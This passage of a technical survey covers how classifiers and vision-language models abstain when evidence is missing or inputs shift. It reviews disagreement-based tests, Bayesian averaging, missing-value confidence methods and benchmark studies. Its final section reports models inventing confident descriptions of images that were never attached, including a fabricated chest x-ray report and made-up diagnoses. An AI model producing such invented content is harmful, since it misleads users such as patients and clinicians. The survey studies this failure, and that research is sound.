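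The results depend on the choice of unlabelled data. If the second network can easily tell the unlabelled images from the training images, it can disagree with the first network on all of them without learning a new feature. In the test with cars and trucks, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed other objects, such as frogs and cats. For the x-ray classifier, a hospital would need unlabelled images that include untreated collapses and healed lungs with a drain. Its archive may well contain both, but the hospital would only know to check for them if it already knew that the drain was a problem.

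In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to avoid the need for unlabelled data. After training a network, the method prevents the next one from using the three strongest input directions of each of the trained network's weight matrices. On images that join a digit to a car or truck, the first networks depended entirely on the digit. Later ones depended heavily on the photograph, and swapping cars for trucks made them wrong more than 60% of the time. Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features together, did not produce this shift.

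The method didn't carry over to larger image networks. A simple classifier trained on the features of ten networks trained this way was 30.4% accurate on a related task, compared with 29.8% for ten networks with different random starts. Yunis suspects that the later networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form. Directly penalising similar internal representations worked better for images but didn't help with language models.

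### Testing a batch of inputs

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use forced disagreement to decide whether a deployed classifier $f$ still suits its inputs. Their method, the Detectron, trains new classifiers $g$ to match the labels in the training data $P$ but contradict $f$ on a small batch $Q$ of new inputs. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

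$$\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\ell(g(x),y) + \lambda\sum_{x\in Q}\tilde\ell(g(x),f(x))$$

Here $\ell$ is ordinary cross-entropy. With $N$ labels, $\tilde\ell$ rewards $g$ for spreading its probability over the labels that $f$ did not choose:

$$\tilde\ell = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\log g_c(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is $1/(|Q|+1)$, or 1/51 with 50 new inputs, so contradicting $f$ on all 50 is meant to count for less than getting one more training example right. Each further classifier trains only on the inputs where all the earlier ones still agree with $f$. If the new inputs resemble the training data, a classifier that fits that data can seldom disagree with $f$ on them. The system raises an alarm when the classifiers disagree with $f$ more often than they do on batches of ordinary held-out inputs.

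With a false alarm rate of 5%, ten tissue images from a new hospital triggered the alarm in 97% of trials. A test based on disagreement in an ordinary ensemble raised the alarm in 10%. On a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 that differs only subtly from the original, the first test raised the alarm in 37% of trials and the ensemble test in 23%.

This test is useful partly because it should not flag the loss of content that the classifier doesn't use. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives the example of blacking out the corners of handwritten digits, which hardly affects accuracy. The test might detect a change that matters, such as a new scanner cropping part of every lung. But it is applied to a batch, so it isn't designed to catch one badly cropped image among many good ones.

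The same classifiers can also reject individual inputs. As Ginsberg and colleagues added more classifiers, accuracy rose on the inputs where all of them agreed with $f$, in both ordinary and changed data. But to reach perfect accuracy, the system had to reject a much larger share of the changed inputs than of the ordinary ones. It also has to train new classifiers for each batch and stop training in time, because flexible networks eventually learn to disagree with $f$ on ordinary inputs too. A model that is too simple may be unable to disagree with $f$ even when the change in the data is harmful.

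The approach builds on a 2020 theory by Goldwasser and colleagues. It guarantees, with high probability, that the rejection rate on ordinary inputs and the error rate on new ones add up to no more than a small chosen number. The guarantee assumes that a fixed rule determines the label from the input, so it doesn't cover a cropped x-ray that is compatible with both labels.

### Averaging over all plausible weights

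A Bayesian neural network extends the idea of an ensemble by averaging predictions over all possible settings of the weights. A setting counts for more the better it fits the training data and the prior, a distribution over weights chosen before training. In principle, the average includes every setting that fits the data, so the prediction should be uncertain when those settings disagree.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed how Bayesian averaging can fail when the inputs change. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the training data gives no information about it. In each network sampled for the Bayesian average, that weight is therefore a random draw from the prior. If noise brightens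 the corners of a new image, each network multiplies the noise by different random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

Positive and negative weights don't always cancel when the sampled networks are averaged, because a ReLU unit turns negative inputs into 0. If a unit would otherwise receive 0 and the noise adds 1 in one sampled network and −1 in another, the outputs are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the unused weights towards zero, so the network ignores the noise. An ordinary ensemble averages several such networks, so it ignores the noise too.

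On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian network was right 44% of the time and a conventionally trained one 69%, although the Bayesian network was more than five points better on clean images. The problem occurs not just with black pixels but with any fixed linear relation among the inputs, such as two pixels that are always equal. A prior that allows little variation in the directions the data never uses improved the results but did not completely remove the problem.

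In the corner-pixel example, noise appears while the digit remains fully visible. The classifier should ignore the noise, so abstaining because the sampled networks disagree would be a false abstention. When a feature that the classifier uses disappears, the same freedom in the weights can make the networks disagree in a way that provides a useful warning.

In the two-feature classifier with values of +1 and −1, the training data determines only the sum of the weights, so sampled networks can divide that sum differently and disagree when a feature is missing. If the sum is 12 and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 6, the weight on feature 1 averages 6 across the sampled networks, with a standard deviation of 4.2. When an example of class A has only feature 1, about 8% of the networks classify it as B. The average confidence in A is about 90%, compared with 99.75% for a single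 network with equal weights.

If the training data also contains many examples with only one feature, the sampled networks agree, and they still agree if that feature is a shortcut that has since become unreliable.

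## What becomes possible when something is known about the missing features

The abstention rules discussed so far use only the input and what networks compute from it. A system can do better if it also has a record of which values are missing, or unlabelled inputs from the setting where it will be used.

### Averaging over the missing value

Suppose a patient's record lacks one laboratory test. Based on the rest of the record, the test has a 60% chance of being positive. The patient has the disease with probability 99% if the test is positive and 5% if it is negative. Of 1,000 such patients, 600 would test positive, and 594 of those would have the disease. The other 400 would test negative, and 20 of those would have it. The correct probability of disease is therefore 614 in 1,000, or 61.4%.

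In general, let $x_O$ be the observed values and $x_M$ the missing ones. The correct prediction averages the predictions for every possible complete input, weighted by how likely each missing value is:

$$P(y \mid x_O) = \sum_{x_M} P(x_M \mid x_O)\, P(y \mid x_O, x_M)$$

A common shortcut is imputation, filling in a single value and running the classifier as usual. Filling in the most likely value, "positive", gives a 99% probability of disease. With a threshold of 90%, the system would answer "disease" for all 1,000 patients and be wrong about 386 of them. Filling in the average value doesn't solve the problem. If a positive test counts as 1 and a negative one as 0, and the logit rises linearly with this value, filling in 0.6 gives 83%.

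Averaging also helps with the cropped x-ray, for which the two-feature classifier predicted "no collapse" with 99.75% confidence because neither the drain nor the edge of the lung was visible. If 30% of complete x-rays show both features and 70% show neither, the average confidence in "no collapse" is 70%, so the system abstains. But this works only if the system has information that the image is cropped. Averaging can't help an untreated patient, because that x-ray is complete and correctly shows no drain.

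### Deciding whether to collect the value

A probability of 61.4% can also arise when the patient has a 61.4% chance of disease whatever the missing test shows. Ordering the test would help the first patient but not this one, yet the average is the same for both.

Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Missing Value Uncertainty*, separate the two cases by looking at the whole distribution of predictions that the missing values could lead to. Let $\Phi$ be the list of class probabilities that the classifier would give if it saw the complete input. Given $x_O$, $\Phi$ is random because $x_M$ is unknown. They define two confidences:

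$$c_{\text{soft}} = \max_j \mathbb{E}[\Phi_j \mid x_O], \qquad c_{\text{hard}} = \max_j P\big(\arg\max_k \Phi_k = j \mid x_O\big)$$

Soft confidence is the averaged probability described earlier. Hard confidence uses only the most likely label for each possible complete input. It is the share of these inputs that have the most common label, which is the probability that this label would still be the prediction after someone collects the missing values.

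The table compares three patients whose missing test would be positive with probability 0.6. As under Chow's rule, an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.1. The last three columns give the expected loss of answering now, of abstaining now, and of choosing the better option once the test result is known.

| Disease probability if positive / negative | Soft confidence | Hard confidence | Answer now | Abstain now | After the test |
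|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 5% | 61.4% | 60% | 0.386 | 0.1 | 0.026 |
| 61.4% / 61.4% | 61.4% | 100% | 0.386 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99% / 75% | 89.4% | 100% | 0.106 | 0.1 | 0.046 |

For the first patient, the test is worth ordering if it costs less than 0.074. For the second, it is worth nothing, so the system should abstain. The third patient shows a gap in the framework. Burnett and colleagues write that when hard confidence is high, more information is unlikely to change either the label or the soft confidence. For this patient, the label can't change, but the test result determines whether the system should answer or abstain, so the test is worth up to 0.054.

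Burnett and colleagues outline an extension that would close this gap, in which the votes are for actions instead of labels. If "abstain" is one of the actions, the third patient gets 60% of the votes for answering and 40% for abstaining, so hard confidence drops to 60%. They also let some errors count more than others. If missing the disease is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the test can't change the decision for the first patient. The label should be "disease" even after a negative test, because a 5% chance of a loss of 20 outweighs a 95% chance of a loss of 1.

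An earlier rule needs no distribution of predictions. Sadhukhan, Palit and Sengupta (2022), in *Reconnoitering the class distinguishing abilities of the features, to know them better*, measure how well each feature separates each pair of classes by comparing a classifier trained on all the features with others that each leave one feature out. When a feature is missing, the system withholds its label if that feature is important for separating the most likely classes. For example, if the top right quarter of a handwritten digit is hidden, the system should withhold its label when the top candidates are 1 and 7, but can still choose between 5 and 6. On five datasets, accuracy was much higher on the inputs the system labelled than on those it didn't. However, the rule uses averages over a whole dataset, so it doesn't show whether the missing feature matters for a particular input.

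### Estimating how stable a prediction is

The direct way to estimate hard confidence is to generate many plausible versions of the missing part, run the classifier on each and count the votes. For images this requires a generative model and is slow. Burnett and colleagues propose a faster method, called Direct Missing Value (DMV):

1. Train an ordinary classifier on complete inputs, then keep it fixed.
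2. Hide part of a complete training input, and record the class probabilities that the classifier gives to the whole input.
3. Train a second network that sees only the visible part, with a mask marking what is hidden. It outputs a distribution over class probabilities, and training raises the likelihood of the recorded ones.
4. For a new incomplete input, draw 1,000 sets of class probabilities from the second network's distribution and count the votes.

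The method doesn't need to generate hidden parts because every training input already contains a real one. From many inputs with similar visible parts, the second network learns how much the first classifier's predictions on the complete inputs vary. If the first classifier is perfect and the second network is flexible enough, the result is the true distribution.

To test the estimates, Burnett and colleagues group inputs by hard confidence and compare each group's average hard confidence with the share of its predictions that stay the same when the hidden part is restored. The average gap is the missing-value calibration error. In one experiment, they hid the top or bottom half of a face and asked whether the person was smiling. In another, they divided CIFAR-10 images into 16 squares and hid each with probability 0.5. The table shows the calibration error after a correction on held-out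 data, except for plain imputation, which has no uncertainty to correct.

| Method | Accuracy, smiling | Calibration error, smiling | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fill in the average image | 70.5% | 0.263 | 32.1% | 0.647 |
| classifier trained on masked images, simple uncertainty estimate | not tested | not tested | 74.7% | 0.074 |
| DMV | 77.1% | 0.070 | 72.3% | 0.046 |
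| 30 generated images | 86.4% | 0.014 | not tested | not tested |

Plain imputation implies 100% confidence, so its calibration error is the share of predictions that changed, which was 65% on CIFAR-10.

Burnett and colleagues describe DMV as comparable to the generated images, while using a small fraction of the computation. In a test on blond hair, DMV took 0.9 seconds and generating 30 images took 5,465 seconds, and the calibration errors were about equal. On smiling, however, DMV was nine percentage points less accurate and its calibration error was nearly five times as high. On handwritten digits, where the visible squares usually determine the label, a classifier trained on masked images was more accurate than DMV (96.9% compared with 92.7%) and had a lower calibration error.

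The calibration error is also flawed, because it compares hard confidence with the stability of the soft prediction, and the hard and soft predictions can be different labels. Suppose the missing test has a 60% chance of being positive, and the chance of disease is 55% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one. The average is 35%, so the soft prediction is "no disease", but 60% of the votes are for "disease". The hard confidence is correctly 60%, while the soft prediction would stay the same after the test only 40% of the time.

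### Values that are missing for a reason

The average is correct only if the weights $P(x_M \mid x_O)$ hold for the patients whose value is missing. Suppose doctors skip the laboratory test for 10% of patients who would test positive and 60% of those who would test negative, and that nothing else affects their choice. Of the 1,000 patients, 60 who would test positive and 240 who would test negative then have no result. Only 20% of the missing tests would be positive, so the probability of disease for these patients is 23.8%, not 61.4%, and the more likely label is "no disease".

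The correct weights are conditional on the value being missing. They are hard to learn because nobody sees the results of skipped tests. If doctors skip the test when a patient is obviously ill, whether the value is missing depends directly on the label, and the probabilities of disease given each test result also change.

Burnett and colleagues tested a mismatch of this kind with maps from the computer game StarCraft. For one model, the regions hidden in training were usually empty, while those hidden in testing usually contained game units. Its accuracy was 71.4% and its calibration error 0.136. A model trained with the same pattern as the test had an accuracy of 76.2% and an error of 0.053, and one trained with regions hidden at random had 75.1% and 0.086. They recommend hiding regions at random in training when the real pattern is unknown. DMV also needs complete inputs for training,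 so it doesn't suit a hospital where most records have gaps.

### Why a guarantee can force abstention everywhere

Often there is no record of which features are missing, but the system has unlabelled inputs from the place where it will be used. These can make a useful guarantee possible where there would otherwise be none. If two rules both fit the training data but disagree on a new input, any answer is wrong under at least one of them. A system that promises few errors whichever rule is true has to abstain on such inputs unless it knows they are rare, which the unlabelled inputs can show.

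*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with numbers on a line. The true rule labels everything inside some interval as positive and everything else as negative, and all the training examples are negative. The positive interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples. Without information about the new inputs, all of them could fall inside that interval. To guarantee few errors, the system must abstain in every gap, which means on every number that was not a training example.

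Suppose the system has 1,000 unlabelled new inputs and no gap contains more than three of them. It can answer "negative" every time and make at most three errors, because an interval that reached beyond one gap would include a negative training example. If 200 of the inputs instead fall into a single gap, the system needs to abstain only there.

### Searching for classifiers that disagree

Goldwasser and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from the training distribution $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from a deployment distribution $Q$, which may differ from $P$ in any way. One rule from a known class determines the labels in both. The method, Rejectron, uses the forced disagreement on which the Detectron later built:

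1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled data.
2. Find a classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training example but contradicts it on as many of the still accepted unlabelled inputs as possible.
3. If it contradicts $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the unlabelled inputs, reject every input on which the two differ and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose the drain and the edge of the collapsed lung always appear together in training, and $h$ uses the drain. A hospital supplies 1,000 unlabelled x-rays, of which 150 show only the edge and 50 only the drain. Step 2 finds the rule that uses the edge, and the system abstains on the 200 x-rays where the two rules differ, which prevents 200 errors. But if $h$ had used the edge, the system would have abstained on the same 200 x-rays even though $h$ would have been right about all of them. Both rules fit the training data equally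 well, and the unlabelled x-rays show that the choice between them matters but not which one is right.

The error guarantee holds because the true rule agrees with $h$ on the training data and is therefore one of the candidates in step 2. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the unlabelled inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, so the method could not have stopped. The method also seldom rejects ordinary inputs, because it never rejects a training example and new inputs from $P$ resemble the training examples.

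With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system wrongly answers at most a share $2\varepsilon^*$ of inputs from $Q$ and rejects at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of inputs from $P$, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class of rules can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with ten weights, $d$ is 10. With 100,000 examples of each kind and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 10%, so the error bound is 20%. With ten million of each, $\varepsilon^*$ falls to 1.2% and the error bound to 2.3%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the dependence on $\sqrt{d/n}$ is unavoidable for some classes, apart from logarithmic factors.

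The guarantee limits rejections on $P$ but not on $Q$, because the system should sometimes reject most of $Q$. The rejection rate on $Q$ is at most the rate on $P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Each search for a disagreeing classifier is one ordinary training run. The training set contains $n+1$ copies of each labelled example and one copy of each accepted unlabelled input, with the label opposite to $h$'s. With 10,000 examples of each kind, the set has about 100 million examples, or 20,000 if the training method accepts weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the method needs at most 20 runs. The proof assumes that every run finds the best classifier in the class, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

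In their experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler method than Rejectron. They trained a model on lower-case letters, then tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A second model learned to tell training inputs from test inputs, and the system rejected whatever looked like a test input. It made few errors and rejected few lower-case letters. But this method would also reject x-rays from a new scanner, even those the classifier labels correctly, so the result is little evidence of how well Rejectron itself works.

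### Minimising the worst case

Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's costs, with 1 for an error and $c$ for an abstention. Their method chooses an abstention probability $a_i$ for each of the $n$ unlabelled inputs so as to minimise the loss under the worst rule that fits the training data:

$$\min_{a}\ \max_{g \in V}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(a_i\,c + (1-a_i)\,\mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \neq h(x_i)]\Big)$$

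$V$ is the set of rules that fit all the training examples. The true rule is unknown, but everything in this formula can be computed from the available data.

In the example with numbers on a line, suppose that each of 1,000 new inputs falls into a different gap. The training data doesn't settle any of their labels, so a system that abstains whenever a label is unsettled would abstain on all of them, with a loss of 0.1 per input if $c = 0.1$. But any rule in $V$ disagrees with "always negative" on at most one of these inputs. Predicting negative for all 1,000 therefore has a worst-case loss of 0.001 per input, so the min-max method answers.

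The expected loss is at most

$$c\,\lVert P-Q\rVert_{\text{TV}} + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

The first term is the penalty for abstaining where the distributions don't overlap, and the second is the usual bound when the distributions are the same. For $d = 10$, $n = 100{,}000$, $c = 0.1$ and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 0.01 + 0.0036. The second term shrinks with $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is possible because the method doesn't separately limit abstentions on $P$.

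Kalai and Kanade also prove a tighter bound for cases where deployment only changes how common some inputs are. For example, if untreated patients make up 5% of the training x-rays and 50% of those in use, the distance is 0.45 and the first bound is 0.049. But no kind of x-ray has become more than ten times as common, so a system that always answers has at most ten times the usual error bound, or 0.036. The tighter bound is the lower of the two. A few untreated patients in the training data can therefore make abstention unnecessary. Without any, the system has to abstain on untreated patients if the rules disagree.

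### Speed, noise and sequences of actions

Without assumptions about the training distribution, fast algorithms are unlikely to exist even for simple rules. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) studies the link between learning under arbitrary covariate shift and reliable learning, in which a classifier may abstain but must make almost no errors. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, explain that the two problems are equivalent. A fast method for learning rules that join features with "and" would also solve a long-standing open problem that most researchers believe is intractable.

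Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume a known, well-behaved training distribution. Their method looks for a polynomial in the features whose average, over inputs that the classifier $h$ labels positive, is much larger in deployment than in training. It rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest and repeats the search, and it does the same for inputs that $h$ labels negative. For rules made of $s$ "and" clauses joined by "or", on $d$ binary features, the running time is $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$, while the best earlier method needed about $d^{\sqrt{s}}$.

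This result assumes that all combinations of the binary features are equally common in training. The drain and the edge would then appear separately as often as together, so a classifier would have plenty of examples to learn the difference from. The algorithm is fast because of this assumption, but the assumption also rules out the shortcut that makes abstention necessary.

Noise weakens the guarantees further. If the best available rule is wrong on 1% of inputs in training and 1% in deployment, and the system may reject 10% of ordinary inputs, the error bound of Chandrasekaran and colleagues is

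$$0.01 + \frac{0.01 + 0.01}{0.1} = 0.21$$

plus a small term for limited data. Some loss is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that with errors of 1% in both settings, no method can guarantee that the error and rejection rates are both below 3.5%.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to systems that take a sequence of actions, such as a self-driving car. The system learns from recorded expert actions in one environment and from recordings of a second environment that show the situations but not the actions. It follows one learned policy, compares it with a small set of other policies that are consistent with the expert's recorded actions, and stops as soon as any of them would act differently.

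The set can be small because of symmetry. If the expert's policy and 99 others were independent random draws from the same collection, each would be equally likely to be the first to differ from the policy in use, so the chance that the expert's policy differs before all 99 others would be at most 1%, however long the drive. The real expert isn't a random draw, but Goel and colleagues proved that some way of choosing the other policies works about as well whichever candidate is the expert's policy. Their work is theoretical, and the method needs recordings of the expert in the new environment.

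### The best rejection rule as a likelihood ratio

These guarantees protect against the worst rule that fits the data. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, ask instead which score would be best if the distributions of right and wrong answers were known. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the best rule accepts an input when

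$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \geq \gamma$$

Among all rules that reject the same share of right answers, this one accepts the fewest wrong ones. It agrees with Chow's rule. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, the odds that an answer is right are

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

so ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by the true probability of being right.

In the example set of 1,000 inputs used for confidence thresholds, the preferred feature was missing from 60 of the 915 inputs classified correctly and 40 of the 85 classified wrongly. If the system knows only whether the feature is present, it can compare how common each case is among right answers and among wrong ones. The ratio of these two rates is $(60/915)/(40/85) = 0.14$ when the feature is missing and 1.77 when it is present. A rule based on this ratio would reject the inputs without the feature first.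 The confidence threshold accepted 32 confident errors among those inputs.

Softmax confidence is optimal by this standard if it equals the probability of being right for every input, which is much stricter than ordinary calibration. If the top two classes also have almost all the probability, the logit margin (the difference between the two largest logits) is optimal too. Neither score can separate the wolf in the snow from the empty snowfield, because both images have the same two-class margin.

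Heng and Soh propose two scores that estimate the ratio from a network's features. They divide labelled training examples into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. The first score, Δ-MDS, compares an input's Mahalanobis distances to the two groups. The second, Δ-KNN, compares distances to the nearest neighbours in each:

$$s(x) = \log\frac{\text{distance to wrongly classified examples}}{\text{distance to correctly classified examples}}$$

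An input four times as far from the wrong examples as from the right ones scores 1.39, and one twice as far from the right examples as from the wrong ones scores −0.69. In practice, the score averages the log-distances to the 25 to 50 nearest neighbours in each group. Heng and Soh also add the logit margin, scaled to a similar size.

They tested a version of CLIP, a vision-language model, and EVA, an image classifier, on ordinary ImageNet photographs, both alone and mixed with newly collected photographs, sketches or corrupted images. The table shows the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels and rescaled so that a perfect ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

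| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| energy score | 1.09 | 0.573 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.619 | 0.284 |
| softmax confidence | 0.479 | 0.264 |
| logit margin | 0.239 | 0.172 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.263 | 0.180 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.235 | 0.188 |
| Δ-MDS and logit margin | 0.193 | 0.157 |
| Δ-KNN and logit margin | 0.187 | 0.166 |

On CLIP, the energy score did slightly worse than a random ordering, and comparing distances to right and wrong examples worked much better than measuring familiarity alone. But most of the gain over softmax confidence comes from the logit margin, which needs no labelled examples. The gain was small on product reviews from new sources, where the best combination scored 0.387 and softmax confidence scored 0.401.

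The ratio scores depend on labelled data to separate right answers from wrong ones. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the combination of Δ-KNN and the margin scored 0.187 with all the labelled examples. With a thousandth of them it scored 0.245, which is no better than the margin alone.

When features are missing, it matters most which errors the labelled examples contain. Heng and Soh define $p_w$ to include every wrong answer in deployment, but they estimate it from mistakes on the training data. If no training x-ray is cropped, a cropped image of a collapsed lung may lie close to many correctly classified healthy lungs and far from any recorded mistake, so it gets a high score. If the network classifies every training example correctly, there are no mistakes to compare with. A hospital could label some cropped x-rays and add the classifier's errors on them to the recorded mistakes, but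 the score would improve only if the network's features differ between cropped and healthy images.

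## What vision-language and language models do when evidence is withheld

A classifier with fixed labels needs a separate rule for abstaining. Language and vision-language models answer in words, so in principle they can say that the image is missing or that the question leaves out a number they need. In tests, they often answer as if nothing were missing.

### Questions about images that nobody attached

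The simplest test is to ask about an image without attaching one. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 such questions for *Mirage* (2026), in 20 categories including chest x-rays, licence plates, circuit diagrams and satellite photographs. They sent the questions as plain text to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and several related models, with no hint that anything was missing. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply said there was no image or showed any other sign of uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage, their term for a confident description of an image the model never received.

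On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. This instruction is common in evaluations and implies that there is an image.

GPT-5 wrote a structured report of clear lungs with no visible collapse when asked to interpret a chest x-ray. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted exactly 98 people in a crowd.

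Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. Answers naming a disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. The prompts falsely stated that the message had one attachment, so the results show what happens when the surrounding software gives the model false information. A hospital system could easily make the same false statement if it adds such a line automatically and the upload then fails.

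The companies' chat applications reported the missing image more often than their APIs did, perhaps because the applications have extra safeguards. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed this advantage. All of these models now have successors.

### Why accuracy hides the failure

Asadi and colleagues then ran standard benchmarks with the images removed. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks. The table gives accuracy with and without images for three of these benchmarks, calculated from the published counts of correct answers.

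| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% → 43.8% | 63.5% → 44.9% | 68.8% → 32.1% | 20% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% → 43.9% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 77.8% → 37.9% | 20% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% → 47.9% | 68.0% → 49.6% | 81.0% → 44.6% | 25% |

If a software fault dropped the images from one in ten of the MicroVQA questions sent to GPT-5.1, its accuracy would fall from 61.5% to about 59.7%. With 1,042 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points, so a developer could easily mistake the drop for chance. More than half of the answers to the affected questions would be wrong, yet they would read like descriptions of real images.

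The 70% to 80% figure overstates how much models can infer from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. On balanced yes/no questions, a model that falls from 85% to 50% without images keeps 59% of its accuracy but is only performing at chance. Without images, GPT-5.1 kept 57% of its above-chance accuracy on MicroVQA, and Gemini 3 Pro kept only 25%. When accuracy is measured above chance, Gemini 3 Pro's results on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM are exceptions to Asadi and colleagues' statement that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them.

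However, the text does contain strong clues. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest x-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the large vision-language models in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, which would not help with a new patient.

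One proposed remedy is to remove every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This removed about three quarters of each of the three benchmarks in the table. Many of those questions would be removed by chance, since three models guessing independently among five options would get at least one right answer on 49% of questions. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 was right only 15.4% of the time with the images, which is worse than guessing. That could happen if the model often gives the same answer with and without the image, because the remaining questions are all ones it got wrong without the image.

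Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tried to write questions that text alone can't answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one question for each of 540 images from the image alone, and three more for each with help from an existing question. Without the images, six open-weight models were right only 1% to 9% of the time, even on the existing questions, where they scored 40% to 69% with the images. So the high scores without images in the *Mirage* study don't carry over to every benchmark or model. But low accuracy doesn't show that a model abstains, because a refusal and an invented answer both count as wrong. Human reviewers also corrected 43% of the reference answers for the questions written from images alone.

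### Telling the model that the image is missing

In another test, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess. It was less accurate on all three benchmarks in the table than when they asked the same questions without mentioning the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and unchanged in two.

Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess the answers without one. If a model does better when it behaves as though the image were there than when it is asked to guess, this check misses some of those questions.

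The result also matters for abstention because one added instruction changed how the model answered, even though the question and the missing image were the same in both conditions. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes. In one, it cautiously reasons from the text, and in the other, it invents an image and draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. The experiment can't confirm this, because the instruction included both a statement that the image was missing and a request for a guess with reasons. A prompt with only the statement would separate the two effects. The test also covered just one model. Even so, it suggests that software that detects a failed upload should tell the model.

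### Refusals depend on the model and the question

*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs of the same scene. It also reports how often four open-weight models refused to answer without the photographs. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B answered every question. Gemma 4 31B refused almost all questions of two types and hardly any of the third.

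| Question | Refusals by Gemma 4 | Accuracy of Gemma 4 without photographs | Accuracy of Qwen3-VL without photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the two views consistent? | 300 of 300 | 0% | 50% |
| Is object B closer to A or to C? | 293 of 300 | 1.7% | 63.7% |
| How many of these objects are there? | 21 of 700 | 25.7% | 24.1% |

All three prompts required a fixed format, such as "Answer: YES" or a single integer. Gemma 4 broke the format to refuse the questions about consistency and distance but almost always gave a number when asked to count. The counting prompt also ruled out explanations, which may have discouraged refusals. A developer who tested Gemma 4 only on consistency would wrongly conclude that it always reports a missing image.

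The accuracy columns give higher scores to models that answer when they should decline. On the consistency questions, Qwen3-VL answered and scored 50%, while Gemma 4 correctly declined and scored 0%. With Chow's losses of 1 for an error and 0.1 for an abstention, the average loss is 0.5 for Qwen3-VL and 0.1 for Gemma 4.

Suhas and colleagues also tested two models newer than any in the *Mirage* study, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only with the photographs present.

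### When part of the image remains

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on whether a named object is in a picture. These models turn an image into a sequence of vectors, called image tokens, before their language component processes it. Deleting a random 75% of these tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about three points, whereas removing the whole image brought every model close to chance. The remaining tokens may still describe most of the picture, because the image encoder has already mixed information from different parts of it, so the small drop isn't necessarily a fault.

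Covering the object is a more direct test. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 96% of intact pictures that contained the object. It still answered "yes" 90% of the time when a black mask covered exactly the object's pixels, and 74% when a black rectangle covered the object and its immediate surroundings. The exact mask leaves the outline visible, so some of those answers were reasonable. Lan and colleagues also replaced the object with an unrelated one, which makes "no" the right answer. Six models still answered "yes" to between 27% and 63% of these questions.

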